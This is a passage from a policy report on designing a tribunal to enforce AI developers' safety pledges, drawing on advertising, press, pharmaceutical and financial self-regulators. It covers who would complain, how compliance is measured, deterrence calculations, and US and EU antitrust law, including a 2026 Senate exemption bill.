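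Complete anonymity has another drawback. In 2025 the PMCPA could not contact the people behind 58 complaints about drug companies, so it could not ask them for more evidence. It took forward 19 of those complaints, compared with 81 of the other 134. IPSO offers a better model for insiders, at least on paper. It has a confidential hotline for people whom a publisher has asked to break the code, and its board can use their reports to open its own inquiry. The employee can then remain a source while the tribunal takes responsibility for the case. But IPSO does not require a publisher to supply information for such an inquiry if doing so would breach a legal duty of confidentiality, and an AI developer might interpret that exception broadly.

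Outside evaluators, who test models for developers, could know nearly as much about their own part of the work. They could report, for example, that a developer gave them two days for testing when it had promised two weeks. But they usually work under confidentiality agreements and need the developer's permission to test its next model. NAD would accept their complaints but tell the developer who they were. The PMCPA can invite evidence from third parties, and an evaluator might find it easier to answer a tribunal's questions than to accuse a client.

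### Rivals and customers

Rival developers have the money and expertise to bring a complaint. They can test a released model and compare the results with its maker's claims, though they can't see the maker's internal records. NAD, the ASA and the PMCPA would accept their complaints, but IPSO's rule would exclude them.

Competitors might hesitate to complain because the accused company could file a complaint of its own. In 2025 NAD published ZenBusiness's challenge to Tailor Brands over a service for forming companies, and later Tailor Brands' challenge to ZenBusiness. An advertiser cannot include a counter-challenge in its response to NAD, but it can file one separately. This risk does not always deter competitors. Verizon has traded challenges with both AT&T and T-Mobile. But those companies argue about prices and network coverage, and a frontier developer might be more reluctant to start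 a dispute over whose safety record is worse.

Developers also depend on one another. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Google, a competitor that has invested in it. Complaints between rivals carry some antitrust risk.

A rival could avoid these problems by paying somebody else to complain. Under its *Broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures* (2024), the ASA treats a complaint as a competitor's if it has reasonable grounds to think that someone made it on a competitor's behalf. An AI tribunal should adopt a similar rule and ask campaign groups who funds them, since the money may come from AI companies or their investors.

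Business customers know how a model behaves in their own products, and large ones may have negotiated written safety assurances. But business customers rarely know what happened before the model's release, and a company that has built its software around one model may avoid antagonising the supplier. NAD would accept complaints from both businesses and ordinary users, but its 2025 figures suggest that ordinary users would seldom complain.

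### Campaign groups and governments

Campaign groups have fewer commercial ties to protect. They can compare a developer's published pledge with its published reports to establish whether a promised document is late or missing. For example, they could easily check whether Anthropic had kept its promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. But they could not discover that a report omitted a failed test. The PMCPA and the ASA would accept their complaints without charging a fee, whereas IPSO would expect them to represent an affected group or to be seeking to correct a significant inaccuracy.

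Some governments know much more. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release, but developers give it access voluntarily and might withdraw it after a public accusation. NAD's rules are broad enough to let a government agency file a complaint. An agency with legal powers would have little reason to ask a private panel for a ruling, though it might pass on evidence about a promise that went beyond what the law requires.

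### Cases without a complainant

Since staff and evaluators risk so much by complaining, and most outsiders lack evidence, an AI tribunal would need to open cases itself. NAD's criteria include whether an advertisement raises a new issue and whether consumers cannot judge the claim for themselves. Safety pledges would usually meet both. But NAD and the ASA can monitor advertisements because companies publish them, while an AI tribunal would need regular access to test records, much as FINRA's examiners can inspect a broker's books.

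Developers could also report themselves. The PMCPA encourages drug companies to admit possible breaches and treats each admission as a complaint. It pursued nine such cases in 2023 and four each in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic has disclosed that it finished one set of evaluations three days late. Under a rule like the PMCPA's, that disclosure would have started a case, and a panel would have decided whether the delay broke the company's pledge.

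## Do companies obey the rulings, and do the rulings deter?

Most advertisers that lose a case at NAD or the ASA do what the tribunal asks. It is much harder to show that a ruling prevents the next breach, by the same company or another. The best-known compliance rates come from the tribunals themselves, and a rate of 97% can mean several things.

### What a compliance rate can measure

In August 2024 NAD recommended that ASO, which sells bandages, stop advertising "2x faster healing", and ASO agreed. Kelley Drye's *How Long Do You Have to Comply with an NAD Decision?* reports that the challenger still found the claim on packages and retailers' websites the following January. NAD reviewed the matter again and decided that ASO had removed the claim from some online advertisements but had not done enough elsewhere. The follow-up ended in a referral to government, according to the case list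 from BBB National Programs.

ASO would count as a success in a compliance rate based on advertisers' promises, but as a failure in one based on later checks. Neither rate would show whether ASO made a similar claim about its next product, or whether other bandage makers dropped doubtful claims after reading the decision. A full assessment would therefore measure four things: whether companies agree to comply, whether they actually comply, whether they repeat the breach, and whether the rulings deter others. A tribunal can count promises from its own files, but somebody has to check the market again to measure actual compliance. Measuring repeat breaches takes years of records, and measuring deterrence takes an estimate of what companies would have done without the tribunal.

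### The latest figures from NAD and the ASA

Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General and Social* cites a "reported 97% compliance rate" with NAD's decisions and attributes it to the threat of referral to the FTC. The figure probably counts promises to comply, since NAD closes a case once the advertiser agrees to its recommendations.

The compliance rate depends heavily on which companies are counted. In 2025 NAD told advertisers to change or drop at least one claim in 86 decisions, and it made eight referrals that did not follow a compliance check. If all 86 advertisers agreed and all eight referrals were refusals, 86 of 94 agreed, or 91%. Leaving out companies that refused to take part would raise the rate without any change in advertisers' behavior.

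NAD's follow-up checks are better evidence of actual compliance. Four of the 24 checks it closed in 2025 ended in a referral. Another four concerned T-Mobile, and two of those were successive checks on the same ruling about its wireless plans. But a check may start because a competitor has spotted a problem, as ASO's did, so the referral rate of one in six is probably higher than it would be for advertisers in general.

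The ASA publishes a figure that is closer to actual compliance. ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* reports that it "enforced" 96% of its formal investigations in 2025, just below its target of 97%. The figure can change after publication. ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2024* (2024) put the rate for the first half of 2024 at 88%, but their *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) gave 92% for the same period, possibly because some advertisers complied after the first count. The ASA itself decides what counts as enforced, and formal investigations are a small part of its work.

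Companies amended or removed 22,383 advertisements in 2025 as a result of the ASA's work, 34% fewer than in 2024. This figure does not measure what share of advertisers obeyed a ruling. ASA and CAP report that 94% of the changes in 2024 came from the ASA's own monitoring. The fall could mean that advertisers behaved better or that the ASA looked for different problems.

### What became of NAD's referrals

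Alexander Goldman, a lawyer on NAD's staff, counted how the FTC closed the cases that NAD sent it. BBB National Programs published his results:

| Outcome | 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser returned to NAD | 9 | 4 |
| Advertiser changed or dropped its advertising | 5 | 9 |
| FTC investigated and then took no further action | 1 | 2 |
| FTC took no action | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

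Goldman concludes that ignoring NAD is risky, because the FTC investigated or resolved 15 of 19 cases in each period. This slightly overstates the risk, since in three of those 30 cases the FTC investigated but took no action against the advertiser. In the other 27, the advertiser returned to NAD or changed its advertising. That is 71% of the 38 advertisers, which is still a high rate for companies that had refused to cooperate or comply. Goldman left out cases that were still open and those outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

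A call from the FTC is sometimes enough to make a company cooperate with NAD. The Coldest Water agreed to deal with NAD about a month after its referral, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC*. Implus, however, refused to drop claims that NAD had found customer reviews could not support. Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Referral to FTC Ends with Discontinuance of Claims* reports that the FTC closed the case a year and a half later without enforcement, partly because Implus had by then discontinued a number of the claims. By refusing, Implus may have gained many extra months of advertising at no cost except its lawyers' fees.

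A few referrals have ended much worse for the company. COORGA Nutraceuticals, which advertised a product to eliminate grey hair, agreed to pay $391,335 almost three years after NAD referred it. Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, paid $5.7 million over children's privacy in a case that began with a referral from NAD's sister unit for children's advertising, according to Manatt's *Numbers Don't Lie*.

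NAD averaged 12 referrals a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025), which calls the low numbers a positive sign. But referrals rose from five in 2023 to nine in 2024 and 12 in 2025, much faster than NAD's caseload. Two of the nine advertisers referred in 2024 later returned to NAD. In *Inside NAD 2025* (2025), the law firm Davis+Gilbert expects the FTC to remain an important backstop, though Goldman's figures on the FTC's behavior are several years old and predate two changes of administration.

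### Companies missing from the count

In 2026 NAD referred Iron Rock Ventures, which sells a dietary supplement called thinbi, to regulators because the company never confirmed whether it would follow NAD's recommendations. NutraIngredients' *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators* (2026) describes doubts about whether the company had meaningfully taken part. A compliance rate could count Iron Rock as a refusal or exclude it.

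Some disputes end without a ruling. In 2025 the air-purifier company Vesync challenged four companies from Shenzhen, China, that sold replacement filters. NAD referred two of them to government and closed the other two cases administratively. The figures also exclude misleading advertisements that nobody challenges and those that a company withdraws after a private letter from a competitor.

About two-thirds of the advertisers in Goldman's recent referrals had never taken part in a NAD case before, so a high compliance rate among established advertisers is a poor guide to how newcomers will behave. An AI tribunal could likewise report perfect compliance among its members while a developer that never joined ignored the code.

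### Do companies break the code again?

The most detailed independent study of a tribunal's rulings, *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015), covers the complaints and rulings of Britain's PMCPA and its Swedish counterparts from 2004 to 2012. The PMCPA found a breach in 597 cases and the Swedish bodies in 536, more than one a week in each country. The tribunals marked about 100 cases in each country as especially serious.

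Forty-six companies committed at least one serious breach. Seven committed more than ten each, led by Pfizer with 19. All seven were large companies with many products, which gave them more opportunities to break the rules, so the totals do not show that they were less honest than smaller companies.

Broken undertakings are better evidence that a ruling failed. In 33 of the 597 British cases, or 5.5%, the company had broken the undertaking it signed after an earlier ruling. In Sweden, Bayer kept advertising its erectile dysfunction drug, Levitra, as fast-acting despite three successive rulings on that claim. These are only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, though most companies may have kept their undertakings.

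Repeat misconduct is also common among American financial advisers, many of whom FINRA can bar from the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) followed the country's advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

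The study shows that employers can weaken a FINRA penalty by hiring the offender. It does not prove that the penalties fail, because its records include settlements with customers as well as official discipline, and offenders might have broken the rules even more often without any punishment.

### Do rulings discourage anyone else?

A low breach count may mean that companies are behaving well or that nobody is looking for breaches. Swedish examiners' own monitoring produced 430 complaints, 47% of the total. The PMCPA opened only two cases that way in nine years, so its count depended almost entirely on what other people chose to report.

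Trends in breach rulings can also mislead. Swedish breach rulings fell by 23% over the study period, but the number of promotional items that companies submitted for review fell by 41%, so breaches per submitted item rose by about 30%. Even that comparison is rough, because companies may have moved their promotion from medical journals to forms that they did not have to submit.

*Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* found only 47 complaints under two Canadian codes over ten years, 40 of them from competitors. The body that runs one of the codes reviews promotional material that companies submit, and very few submissions led to complaints. That review may have prevented breaches. Doctors and patients may also not have known they could complain, or may not have thought it worth the trouble.

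Zetterqvist and colleagues conclude that self-regulation in Britain and Sweden did not sufficiently deter drug companies from breaking the rules. They found frequent breaches, but they had no comparable market without a tribunal, so they could not tell how many breaches the two systems had prevented.

Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme promised to reduce pollution and improve safety, but in its early years no outsider checked their work or punished failure. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members in the United States from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly. Companies with poor records may have joined because membership made them look responsible without costing them much.

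A later study of the same programme, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that members' plants released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same economists, found that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. One explanation is that an accident can destroy the company's own plant, while neighbours suffer much of the harm from pollution. If so, AI developers may keep promises to protect their models from theft more reliably than promises that mainly protect people outside the company.

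After the ASA ruled against airlines' environmental claims, monitoring of 140,000 advertisements in April 2024 found only five that broke the rules, according to Gordons' *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025). The timing suggests that the rulings influenced airlines that had not been involved. Some airlines may have stopped mentioning the environment, but that would also have removed the misleading claims.

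The ASA and CAP report that 57% of social media influencers' advertisements carried a proper label in the ASA's 2025 study, up from 35% in 2021. A third of the advertisements in the 2025 study had no label. That study added TikTok, so the 2021 and 2025 figures are not strictly comparable. The ASA also found that 96% of nearly 6,000 online alcohol advertisements appeared to follow the rules, but 48% of those for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems. These surveys measure the whole market and cannot separate the effect of rulings from that of training, legal changes or pressure from platforms.

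### When does breaking the code pay?

A ruling deters a company that thinks only about money if the expected cost of a breach is greater than the gain:

*p × (S + R) > G*

Here *p* is the chance of a ruling against the company, *S* is the sanction, *R* is the value of the reputation and business the company would lose, and *G* is its gain from the breach. The chance is usually lower than it looks, because someone has to notice the breach, complain and win. If each step succeeded half the time, only one breach in eight would end in a ruling. The condition leaves out conscience and carelessness, and many breaches are probably careless.

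For drug companies, *S* has been tiny. Between 2009 and 2012, charges and related costs averaged €765,000 a year for the whole British industry, or 0.0051% of its sales. In Sweden they averaged €447,000, or 0.014%. Over a similar period, the US government recovered an amount equal to about 0.8% of prescription drug sales from whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The British charges, however, are meant to fund the tribunal, not to punish companies.

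Bayer's repeated Levitra claim can be used to illustrate how breaking an undertaking might be profitable even after a charge. The maximum Swedish charge for doing so was about €52,500, according to Zetterqvist and colleagues. The other inputs are assumptions. Suppose the drug sold €5 million a year in Sweden, the claim raised sales by 2% for a year, and 80% of the extra sales was profit. The company would gain €80,000. With a 50% chance of an adverse ruling, the expected charge would be at most €26,250, so repeating the claim would be profitable unless the company also expected a ruling to cause more than €107,500 in lost reputation and business. Even if a ruling were certain, the company would still be €27,500 better off after paying the maximum charge, so better monitoring alone would not solve the problem.

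Suppose an AI developer with annual sales of $50 billion skips a promised biological-risk test and releases its model a month early. Assume the extra month brings in $400 million in sales, half of it profit, for a gain of $200 million. Assume also that the tribunal can fine the developer $1 million, similar to the largest fines the British press regulators can impose. The table compares a tribunal that relies on leaks with one that inspects test records.

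| | Relies on leaks | Inspects test records |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of an adverse ruling | 20% | 80% |
| Total cost needed to outweigh the gain | $1 billion | $250 million |
| Profit the developer must lose, besides the fine | $999 million | $249 million |
| Lost sales this implies, as a share of the year's total | About 4% | About 1% |

The fine makes almost no difference in either case, but inspection reduces the loss of business needed to deter the developer by three-quarters. A power to suspend the model would also help. If each month of suspension cost the developer $200 million, a tribunal that relied on leaks would need to suspend the model for more than five months to outweigh the gain from a breach, while a tribunal with access to the records would need only about five weeks.

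The gain would be smaller if customers were willing to wait a month, and larger if a rival was about to release a better model. It would also depend on how many alternatives customers had. The calculation covers only the developer's own gains and losses, but the test exists to prevent harm to other people. A penalty just large enough to cancel $200 million of profit could still be far too small relative to that potential harm.

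### What makes companies comply?

The evidence is strongest for a credible regulatory backstop. Most of the advertisers that NAD referred to the FTC returned to NAD or changed their advertising, even though the referral gave NAD no new power over them. Companies have to believe that the regulator will review the case, but it does not need to win many lawsuits. Implus's experience suggests that the regulator also has to act quickly.

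Companies also comply more readily when they expect to need the tribunal again. A telephone company that loses at NAD this year may want a ruling against a competitor next year, so it has a reason to keep the system working. Most referred advertisers had no history of using NAD this way. Novo Nordisk accepted two years of suspension and repeated audits to regain full membership of the ABPI, while the early members of Responsible Care could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to earn it. None of this proves cause and effect, since companies that value membership may be more law-abiding anyway.

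Publicity has a weaker record. The PMCPA calls it the main sanction for a breach, but advertising breaches in the medical press did not stop large drug companies from repeatedly committing serious ones. American brokerages still hire people whose bad records are public. Publicity hurt Novo Nordisk more when the company lost its partnership with the Royal College of Physicians because of its suspension. An AI tribunal should therefore send its rulings directly to the developer's largest business customers, who might not notice them on the tribunal's website.

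## When does judging a competitor break antitrust law?

A tribunal can deter AI developers more effectively if large customers act on its rulings, but competitors who arrange for customers to do so may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". The federal government, state attorneys general and private companies can sue, and a private plaintiff that wins normally recovers three times its losses.

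A tribunal run by rivals is an agreement between competitors. Its members might use it to shut a developer out of the market, or to fix a common pace of release by punishing any member that launched sooner than the others liked. Developers might also learn sensitive information about each other, such as launch dates, from its case files.

### Automatic condemnation and the rule of reason

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, or automatically. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the court will not consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. These cases take much longer, and plaintiffs usually lose.

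Only some benefits can justify a restraint on competition under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggests that this decision may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. On that view, AI developers could not justify a boycott by proving that the boycotted model was dangerous, but they could still argue that a tribunal's rulings helped competition by giving customers reliable information.

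### Private courts and boycotts

In the 1930s American dress designers had little legal protection against copying, so they set up the Fashion Originators' Guild. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and over 12,000 retailers signed promises to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. Its trial and appeal panels decided whether a disputed dress was a copy.

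In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the boycott. It called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own "extra-judicial tribunals". The Court held that the FTC was right to exclude the Guild's evidence that copying was harmful and the boycott a reasonable response. Even if copying had been illegal, the designers could not lawfully have combined to punish it this way.

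The Guild's hearings did not help it, because they served to enforce a boycott. An AI tribunal would run a similar antitrust risk if cloud providers agreed in advance to cut off any developer it ruled against, much as WADA's signatories agree to exclude one another. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and also build AI models, so they would be cutting off a competitor.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned two Texas securities firms that did not belong to the Exchange but relied on direct telephone lines to its members. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines, gave the firms no warning and refused to tell them why. The Supreme Court held that the disconnection would have been automatically illegal in an ordinary industry. The Exchange's duty to regulate its members under federal securities law might have excused it, but only if the Exchange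 had given the firms notice, reasons and a hearing.

An unfair procedure does not always make an exclusion illegal. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers, expelled Pacific Stationery without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal. For that, Pacific would first have had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete.

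An AI tribunal could therefore probably expel a member with little antitrust risk if membership brought little more than a logo. But if major customers or insurers required membership, an expelled developer could lose much of its business. That threat would make the tribunal's sanctions effective, but also riskier in court.

### When a competitor influences the ruling

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers and answers questions about what it means. In 1971, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, had just won over an important customer. One of McDonnell & Miller's executives was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman wrote a reply suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's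 was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law for a misleading reply to an inquiry about its boiler code. Two officers of a society subcommittee, one of whom worked for a competitor of Hydrolevel, had helped arrange the reply, which implied that Hydrolevel's fuel cutoff for boilers was unsafe. The society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but the two men had acted with its apparent authority, and customers trusted the reply because it came from the society. An AI tribunal could face the same liability if a panel member employed by one developer wrote a misleading decision about another.

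Competitors can also take over a process while obeying its rules. The National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring when makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The recruits included a sales director's wife, and organisers directed the group by walkie-talkie. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

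Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipes for wiring, argued that it had merely been lobbying, because many governments adopt the association's code as law. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). It accepted that private standards can help competition, but only if safeguards prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the standards. Rules about voting on the code would therefore matter as much to an AI tribunal as rules about who sits on the panel.

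### When government supervision protects a tribunal

Under American law, states may replace competition with regulation, but they cannot simply let competitors do the regulating. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, and six of its eight members were practising dentists. It sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service they often sold for less than dentists did. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board needed active state supervision to be immune from antitrust law. A state official with no stake in the market had to review the substance of particular decisions, not merely have the power to do so, and be able to veto or change them.

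Federal supervision protects a private body under a different rule. If antitrust law would clearly conflict with a system of federal regulation, courts may infer that Congress did not intend antitrust law to apply. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Exchange could fix its members' commissions because the SEC had authority over the rates and had actively reviewed them. Such price fixing would normally be a clear violation. *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) applied similar reasoning to banks that sold newly issued shares.

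The Exchange lacked this protection in *Silver* because the SEC could not then review how it treated a particular firm. FINRA is in a much stronger position because the SEC can overturn its disciplinary rulings. NAD is not supervised in this way, and its referrals to the FTC would not give it immunity. The same would be true of an AI tribunal with voluntary referral.

### The European test

European courts give more leeway to rules that serve the public interest, but they examine the sanctions closely. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar association rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the Court held that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law.

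The Court applied this test to a sports tribunal's penalties in *Meca-Medina* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers had tested positive for a banned steroid, and CAS had reduced their four-year bans to two years. The swimmers argued that the anti-doping rules broke competition law. The Court accepted that competition law applied and that an excessive penalty could violate it, but found that the swimmers had not shown theirs was excessive.

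The International Skating Union lost a similar argument in December 2023. It ran the main speed-skating championships and could ban skaters for life for competing in a rival organiser's unauthorised event. The Court ruled that a body with this power needs transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, proportionate sanctions and effective review by a court. Without these safeguards, the union's rules were anticompetitive by their nature, so it could not rely on *Wouters*. The Court also objected that the rules sent disputes exclusively to CAS, which made it harder for skaters to get a proper ruling on EU competition law.

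The union was in effect judging people who wanted to work for its competitors. An AI tribunal controlled by established developers would have the same conflict of interest if it ruled on a newcomer's right to release a model.

### What makes a tribunal safer?

The American and European cases suggest six safeguards:

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A panel with no stake in the result | A competitor uses a ruling to win sales | *Hydrolevel* |
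| Criteria published before the case | Members invent a reason to punish a newcomer | *International Skating Union* |
| Notice, a hearing and written reasons | Members exclude a rival that has done nothing wrong | *Silver* |
| Sanctions in proportion to the breach | A minor lapse costs a company its market | *Meca-Medina* |
| An appeal, with access to the courts | Nobody corrects a biased decision | *International Skating Union* |
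| No duty to boycott the losing company | The ruling becomes a collective refusal to deal | *Fashion Originators' Guild* |

None of these safeguards gives a tribunal immunity in the United States, but they make it easier to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason and to accept that the tribunal's purpose is genuine. The last is probably the most important. A tribunal can tell a developer's customers that the company skipped a promised test, as long as each customer then decides for itself what to do.

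### Could developers judge one another's pledges?

The legal scholar Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, doubts that genuine safety cooperation would usually break antitrust law. Joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive the rule of reason. An agreement to pause development after a model fails a safety test is much riskier, because a court might treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output.

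Felstead also considers a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which every developer separately hires the same auditor. If one developer's model fails, the auditor notifies the others, and they pause similar work. An independent auditor using objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but one developer's failure would still suppress the others' output.

A tribunal could avoid that problem by judging each developer only on its own pledge. A ruling that OpenAI had broken its promise would not require Anthropic to do anything. But once a company joined the tribunal, its rivals would help enforce a pledge that it could previously have dropped at any time. A plaintiff might call this an agreement to slow down, especially if the pledge was to halt development. The tribunal could reduce this risk by starting with promises to run tests and publish reports.

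Gathering evidence is a separate problem, because judging some pledges requires information about competitors' models. One example is Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead. Felstead warns that sharing release dates or details of unreleased models could weaken competition even without a formal agreement. The tribunal's own staff would need to hold such information, and no employee of a rival developer should see it.

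In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The complaint also treats Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The allegations may fail, but developers' lawyers will probably be more cautious about any joint body while the case continues.

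### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill on July 23, 2026 that would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. The bill builds on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped develop the proposal.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt some information-sharing from antitrust law. It would also exempt agreements between companies to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. Both exemptions cover only listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, theft of models by hostile states and loss of human control. A company that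 relied on either would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety reasons. The government could still seek an injunction if the cooperation was likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill does not mention tribunals, rulings or penalties. Its protection for companies that share information to investigate a risk might cover a developer that gave its test records to a panel. An agreed suspension of one dangerous model might also be protected. But a promise to obey any future suspension probably would not be, because nobody could yet describe the specific risk to the Justice Department. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to fines, expulsion, and a case about a late report that created no listed danger.

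The bill is less clear about boycotts. It excludes them from the exemption for sharing information, but does not repeat that exclusion in the exemption for delays and limits. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists boycotts as still forbidden without distinguishing between the two exemptions, so a tribunal would be unwise to assume that the second one allows them.

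The House version went to the Judiciary Committee. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on September 15 that the proposal was now part of the annual defense bill, but that no AI legislation was likely to pass before the end of the year. Two days later, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) wrote that senators had secured its inclusion earlier in the year. The exemption does not appear to have become law.

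It also has critics. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argues that dominant developers would define the safety rules for everyone else (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). His objection would be weaker if outsiders wrote the code and sat on the panel, but the bill does not require either.

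### The Defense Production Act

The president could protect an AI tribunal without a new law. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would create an early version of a supervised SRO. The Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under such an agreement. In 2020 the federal government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

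The president would have to find a threat to national defence or preparedness, and the attorney general would have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. Government officials would supervise the companies' meetings, and the agreement would expire after five years unless renewed. The antitrust defence covers only conduct within the agreement's scope, so the agreement would need to describe the panel's powers and penalties in detail. Such an agreement would be easier to justify for judging a broken promise about biological-weapons testing than for judging a missed publication date.

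The route also depends on the president's support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's response to the companies' request for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. An administration that sees the request as moat-digging might not want to sponsor even a narrower agreement among the same companies.

### Is antitrust law the reason there is no AI tribunal?

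Fear of antitrust law has limited some cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. They had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security, which quotes his testimony, reports that employees of leading developers also cite their lawyers' concerns in private, though its writers have an interest in presenting the problem as serious.

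American advertisers have judged one another's claims through NAD since 1971 without an antitrust exemption. The British advertising, press and drug tribunals also appear to operate without one. NAD reduces its antitrust risk by keeping competitors' employees off its appeal panels, judging claims against published standards and letting advertisers decide whether to comply. The ASA goes further when it asks media companies to refuse an advertisement, and an American tribunal would need legal advice before copying that sanction.

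Antitrust law helped end one American advertising code. The National Association of Broadcasters' code limited advertising time on television and restricted advertising more than one product in a short commercial. In 1982 a federal court held the second rule automatically illegal because it could force advertisers to buy more airtime, and the association then gave up the code. The case concerned rules that affected the supply and price of advertising time, whereas NAD only judges whether advertisements are truthful. An AI tribunal could similarly rule on whether a developer ran its promised tests without deciding how many models the industry should release.

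Some AI companies and lawyers also think existing law lets AI companies cooperate on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company did not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, Claims Journal reported. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

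Antitrust law is a good reason not to let an AI tribunal organise a boycott or set a common pace of development, but it doesn't adequately explain why there is no tribunal at all, even one that only investigates complaints and publishes its findings. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intended to challenge a proposed tribunal. The letter would not stop private lawsuits, and Just Security objects that the process often takes months. That is too slow for an urgent security problem, but setting up a tribunal would take months anyway.

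## Why does the Frontier Model Forum not judge its members?

The Frontier Model Forum would be the obvious organisation to run a tribunal for AI safety pledges. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to Congress in June 2026, lists the same six members. xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, is not among them. The Forum funds research, publishes guidance and helps its members warn one another about risks, but it appears never to have ruled on whether a member broke a pledge.

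### What the Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three purposes: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. One report, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), describes the safeguards that members use or are researching, and their known limitations. Because the report only describes them, a member that stopped using one would not be breaking a rule.

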